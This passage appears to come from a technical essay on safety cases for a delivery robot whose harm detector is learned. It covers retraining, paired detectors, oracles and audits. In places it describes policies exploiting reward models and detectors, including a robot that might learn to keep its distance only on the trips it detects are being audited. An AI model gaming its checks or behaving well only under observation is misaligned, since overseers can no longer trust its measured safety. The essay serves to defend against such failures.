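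The figure of 87 also depends on a very poor classifier. With curves one standard deviation apart, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts only 9% of safe ones. With curves five standard deviations apart, the gate would accept 99.6% of safe changes at the same error rate. Under the same budget of one in a million per step, it would accept about 600,000 safe changes, more than the 500,000 credited to the proof-based gate. Over a billion steps with the same total budget, it would accept only about 16% of safe changes and fall behind the proof-based gate. Real detectors with blind spots may do worse than these curves suggest, but the gap between 87 and 500,000 does not show how much proof adds in general.

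The overlap assumption causes a deeper difficulty. It requires that any region with a positive probability of containing a safe change also has a positive probability of containing an unsafe one. This is false for the parameters themselves, because the proof-based gate accepts a region that contains only safe changes. The assumption can hold only for a summary that leaves out relevant information, and Scrivens defines classifiers as working from such a summary. A classifier that received the size of each change could apply the same rule as the proof-based gate, so the gate's advantage comes from knowing m and L.

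Those quantities are hard to obtain for the delivery robot. In the simulation, the obstacles were circles with known positions, so a program could calculate the distance m. A proof that the robot keeps a metre from people requires a formal description of where people are, and the operator trained a detector because nobody could write one. Scrivens's guarantee also covers only a fixed list of situations (100 pairs of start and destination in the main experiment), and no such list exists for a street.

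Proof is still useful for what engineers can describe mathematically. They can prove how far the robot travels before it stops, given its speed and a minimum grip on the pavement, and they can use a shield to keep it slow enough to stop in time. They could also use Scrivens's method to show that a small update to the steering software preserves those properties. But they have to estimate the probability that the detector misses the person in front of the robot by testing it in each state, searching thoroughly enough to find cases like the dark coats.

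## Retraining the detector, adding a second one and auditing both

When testers find a case like the dark coats, engineers can retrain the detector on the misses, add a second detector, or have people check a sample of trips. These repairs support different premises of the safety argument, and further training of the robot can undo some of them.

### Retraining on what the agent does

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that retrains a success classifier while the robot learns. The user supplies examples of success. After each round of training, VICE adds the states the robot has visited to the classifier's examples of failure and updates the classifier. If the classifier wrongly approved one of those states, the state is now labelled a failure, so its score falls and the robot no longer gains by returning to it. Real successes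 that the robot reaches are also labelled failures, but the user's examples keep their scores up.

Singh and colleagues combined VICE with "active queries" to a person. At fixed intervals, their system shows the person the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last query, and the person says whether it is a success. A person answered 25 to 75 queries per task, covering fewer than 1 in 200 of the states the robot visited. The table gives success rates over ten trials with a real robot arm.

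| Task | No retraining | Queries only | VICE only | VICE and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Place a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Wrong approvals probably only partly explain why the robot learned nothing without retraining. In simulation, a reward given only for true success also failed in almost every run of a door-opening task. VICE and the queries may therefore have helped partly by giving the robot a reward that rises gradually as it approaches success.

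VICE can't be applied directly to a harm detector. It labels everything the robot does as failure, which is nearly correct for an untrained robot because it fails at almost everything. But 99% of the delivery robot's trips are harmless, so labelling every trip as a violation would nearly always be wrong. The detector would learn to flag any trip that differs from a set of known harmless ones. That would pull the robot back towards familiar behaviour without making the detector better at recognising close passes.

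Active queries do carry over, because a person supplies each label. For the delivery robot, asking about the highest-scoring states would mean reviewing the fastest trips with no reported violation. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), which learns an unknown safety cost from an evaluator's feedback, requests feedback on unfamiliar behaviour instead.

With either choice, the robot must cause harm before anyone can label it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) avoids this by asking people about behaviour the agent has not carried out. The resulting model recognised every unsafe state in a test set, although the agent had visited none during training. Methods that could ask only about visited states learned little about unsafe ones, and their agents often crashed in deployment.

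Developers can also collect difficult cases in advance. For each task, *PAKT* (2026) trains a success classifier on about 3,000 images of failure and 1,500 of success. The failures include near misses, such as a memory module touching the wrong slot of a computer. The classifier then stays fixed while the robot learns, so it cannot adapt to an error that first appears during training.

Retraining can also make a detector too cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model against a policy to remove overestimates, and warns that too much pessimism makes the agent exclude good policies. A delivery robot with an overly cautious detector might never pass anyone.

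Even several rounds of retraining leave some errors that the policy can exploit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small language models, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. In each round they labelled new answers from the latest policy, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed, but the gains faded after three rounds and some exploitation remained after four.

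Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, because policies that had already exploited a reward model often failed to recover. The delivery robot's operator should therefore retrain the robot from its reference policy after repairing the detector.

### Repairing known misses

Retraining on known errors works well against those errors. Gupta and Joshi describe how Li, Wu and Liu repaired a judge of the kind that had approved empty answers by searching for short pieces of text that made the judge approve wrong answers, then training it on them. Over ten training runs, the mean number of wrong approvals fell from 655 to 42. The median fell from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the drop in the mean. The repair prevented all eight collapses that wrong approvals had caused on two datasets.

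A fresh search against the repaired judges still found inputs that they wrongly approved 8.75% to 31% of the time. The fall to 42 reflects what one kind of policy found during training. An agent that searches harder or trains for longer may come closer to the results of the fresh search, which show what a determined searcher could find.

The repair still matters for a bound that covers every state. Before the repair, similar searches found wrong-approval rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. A detector that misses 90% of violations in its worst state allows ten times as much harm as it reports. If the worst rate were 31%, it would allow about 1.45 times as much (1/0.69). But the true worst rate may be higher than any rate a search finds.

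### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already tried this cycle of search and retraining, with people doing the searching. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues wanted a language model to continue stories without describing an injury to any character. The model proposed a sentence, and a classifier rejected it if the estimated chance of an injury was above a very low threshold.

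Contractors first labelled ordinary story passages to train the classifier. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier passed.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still passed.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score.

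The average time a contractor needed to find a new miss rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. A test on 2,447 randomly collected passages with an injury did not show this improvement, because every version of the classifier missed two or three of them.

The classifier remained easy to defeat. If contractors find misses at a constant average rate of one every 26 minutes, an hour's search finds at least one about 90% of the time. The result also depends on who searches, since the researchers found more serious misses with the tool than the contractors did.

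The final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this barely affected the quality of the stories because the model could propose another sentence. If a detector rejects a robot's movement on a narrow pavement, the robot may have no other movement to propose. Ziegler and colleagues used the classifier only as a filter and did not train the language model against it, so their results don't show whether such training would have led the model to the violations the classifier still missed.

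### Two detectors with the same blind spot

A second detector helps if it reports violations that the first one misses. Suppose each misses a share p = 1% of violations, and a report from either one counts. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of violations. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

For ρ = 0.3 this is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0031, or about 0.3%. The second detector then cuts misses by a factor of about three instead of 100. If each detector flags 5% of harmless trips, the pair may also flag as many as 10%.

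The operator can check whether the two detectors' misses are correlated by running the second detector on 100 violations that the first one missed. The second should miss about one of them if the misses are independent, and about 31 if their correlation is 0.3.

Such correlations can arise when low sun blinds two cameras that face the same way, or when two networks are trained on the same footage that lacks examples of dark coats. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so its misses are probably less correlated with a camera's.

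Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

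9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one.

Some of those errors may reflect debatable labels, because Kohli deliberately included questions that people disagreed on. Errors in detecting harm may be more or less correlated than errors in this task. The number of effective votes describes how much a panel gains from voting, so a safety case still needs a direct count of the violations that every detector misses.

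Training can make joint misses more common. If a report from either detector brings a penalty, a close pass escapes the penalty only when both miss it, so training favours those passes. Keeping the second detector out of training removes that incentive. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the second detector would catch about 69% of the violations that the first one misses under the reference policy. That share can still change, because the violations that training reinforces may not be typical of the first detector's misses.

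### Using an oracle during training

An oracle is a trusted but costly check of whether harm occurred, such as an observer who follows the robot. Egashira and colleagues tested how often training needs one by replacing the faulty checker in their arithmetic experiments with a perfect one at regular intervals.

Using the perfect checker every 10 steps fixed the milder cases, in which accuracy had levelled off too early. The models learned more slowly but kept improving. When "python" was the trigger, using the checker every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the checker every 2 steps. Over 500 steps of 256 answers each, that increases the number of answers to check from 12,800 to 64,000.

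The earlier delivery robot example shows why the frequency of checks matters. Squeezing past people in shade saves the robot 20 seconds, a reported violation carries a penalty equivalent to 30 seconds, and the detector reports 60% of close passes there. If an observer also checks a random tenth of trips, the chance of a penalty rises to 64%, and a close pass still gains 20 − 0.64 × 30 = 0.8 seconds on average. If the observer checks half of all trips, the chance is 80% and a close pass loses 4 seconds on average. The incentive disappears when the observer checks more than one trip in six. This assumes that the robot cannot tell which trips the observer is checking. If it can, it may learn to keep its distance only on those trips.

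In most of the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the perfect checks did not remove the trigger. The models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty checker ended up approving every wrong answer they gave. Further training without the perfect checks would therefore not have favored correct answers over wrong ones. An operator who relies on such an oracle has to keep using it whenever the robot trains.

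### Choosing the trips to audit

An oracle that supplies rewards is part of training, so an audit has to measure the result separately. The usual signs of progress can all look good while a particular failure becomes more common.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from about 14% to 25%. When the simulator's record of the drawer supplied the reward instead, success rose and wrong-drawer failures stayed about the same. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

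Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures hardly moved any drawer and scored low. But opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, almost as high as the 0.64 for successes and far above the 0.32 average for all attempts. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer failures.

This explanation led to a check that engineers can run before training. People or a simulator label several hundred attempts by the untrained policy, and engineers compare the average score of each kind of failure with the average score of the attempts it could replace. If the failure's average is higher, the check predicts that the failure will become more common. The prediction held in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made it before training.

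The delivery robot's operator would need a much larger sample for this check. The wrong-drawer failures occurred in 14% of attempts, but missed violations happen on 1 trip in 10,000, so a sample of 500 trips would probably contain none.

After training, the audit has to use trips by the optimized policy, because the detector's miss rate on them may differ from its miss rate on the reference policy's trips. The audit must also include trips without a report, because observers who review only reported trips can count false alarms but can't find misses.

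Observers can still check suspicious trips more often, provided that every trip has a known chance of selection. Suppose the robot makes a million trips, 100,000 of them in shade. Observers check 1 in 10 of the trips in shade and 1 in 100 of the others, 19,000 trips in all. They find 8 missed violations in shade and 1 elsewhere. Each one in shade represents 10 and the other represents 100, so the estimate is 180 in a million trips, or 1.8 in 10,000. Dividing 9 by 19,000 would give 4.7 in 10,000. Active queries cannot provide this estimate because they pick only the cases with the highest scores.

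Audited trips must stay out of training unless the operator draws a fresh sample to measure the retrained detector. If engineers retrain the detector on the 9 missed violations, it will probably report all 9 when they run it again, even if it still misses most others of the same kind.

### When the audit becomes a target

A developer who uses audits to choose between versions of the robot will favour lucky results, so an audit can lose its value even if no audited trip enters training. Suppose the developer audits 20 versions on 30,000 trips each and releases one with no missed violation. If every version is slightly above the limit of 1 in 10,000, each has about a 5% chance of passing, and there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes.

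To keep that chance at 5%, the developer could require about 60,000 trips without a missed violation from every version, or 1.2 million trips altogether. Choosing one version using other data and auditing only that one takes fewer trips, because the audit needs only 30,000 fresh ones. If that version fails, any later attempt counts as another try and needs a stricter test.

Choosing between versions by their audit results can also favour those whose violations the audit misses. If the observers stand mostly at crossings, a version that passes people closely in side streets will still do well. A developer who keeps discarding versions until one passes the audit may therefore end up with one that violates the rule in side streets. A larger sample from the same crossings would not reveal this.

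A check that was not used in training can still share the training checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe language models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The models' answers exploited both those judges and the "gold" judge meant to measure true quality. An audit is therefore stronger if it uses a different source of evidence, such as a measured distance rather than another reading of the same camera images.

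### What the safety case should record

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, with an uncertainty interval. These error rates can change a lot. In one result they report, a checker without access to the right answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

The delivery robot's safety case should record the number of missed violations as well as the miss rate, because training can raise the miss rate just by removing violations that the detector reports. If missed violations also become more frequent, that suggests training has reinforced them.

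The safety case should also record who carried out each directed search for misses, how long they searched, what tools they used and what they found. Finding no misses in an hour's search by one contractor is much weaker evidence than finding none in a month's search by several teams who could change the lighting, the clothing and the robot's path. The record should include misses that engineers have since fixed, because they show which kinds of case the detector was weak on.

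Finally, the safety case should list the changes that would void its claim:

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers train the robot further or let it choose among more routes | The audit of the robot's trips | Audit fresh trips |
| Engineers retrain the detector or replace the camera | Miss rates, joint misses and search results | Measure and search again, and repeat the audit if the detector filters the robot's movements |
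| The robot moves to a new district, or the season changes | The share of trips in each condition | Count the conditions again and audit the ones that have become more common |
| Engineers train on audited trips or use them to choose a version | The audit's independence | Audit a fresh sample |
| Someone finds a new kind of miss | The claim that tests covered the conditions that matter | Measure how often it occurs under the current policy |

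Seasons change gradually, so the operator needs to know what share of trips in low sun would make the claim lapse. Suppose the audit shows that missed violations happen on at most 0.5 trips in 10,000, half the limit, and the operator cautiously assumes that they all happen in low sun. If the robot behaves the same way whenever the sun is low, the claim holds until the share of trips in low sun has doubled. The operator can calculate that share from the time and direction of each trip, without using the detector.
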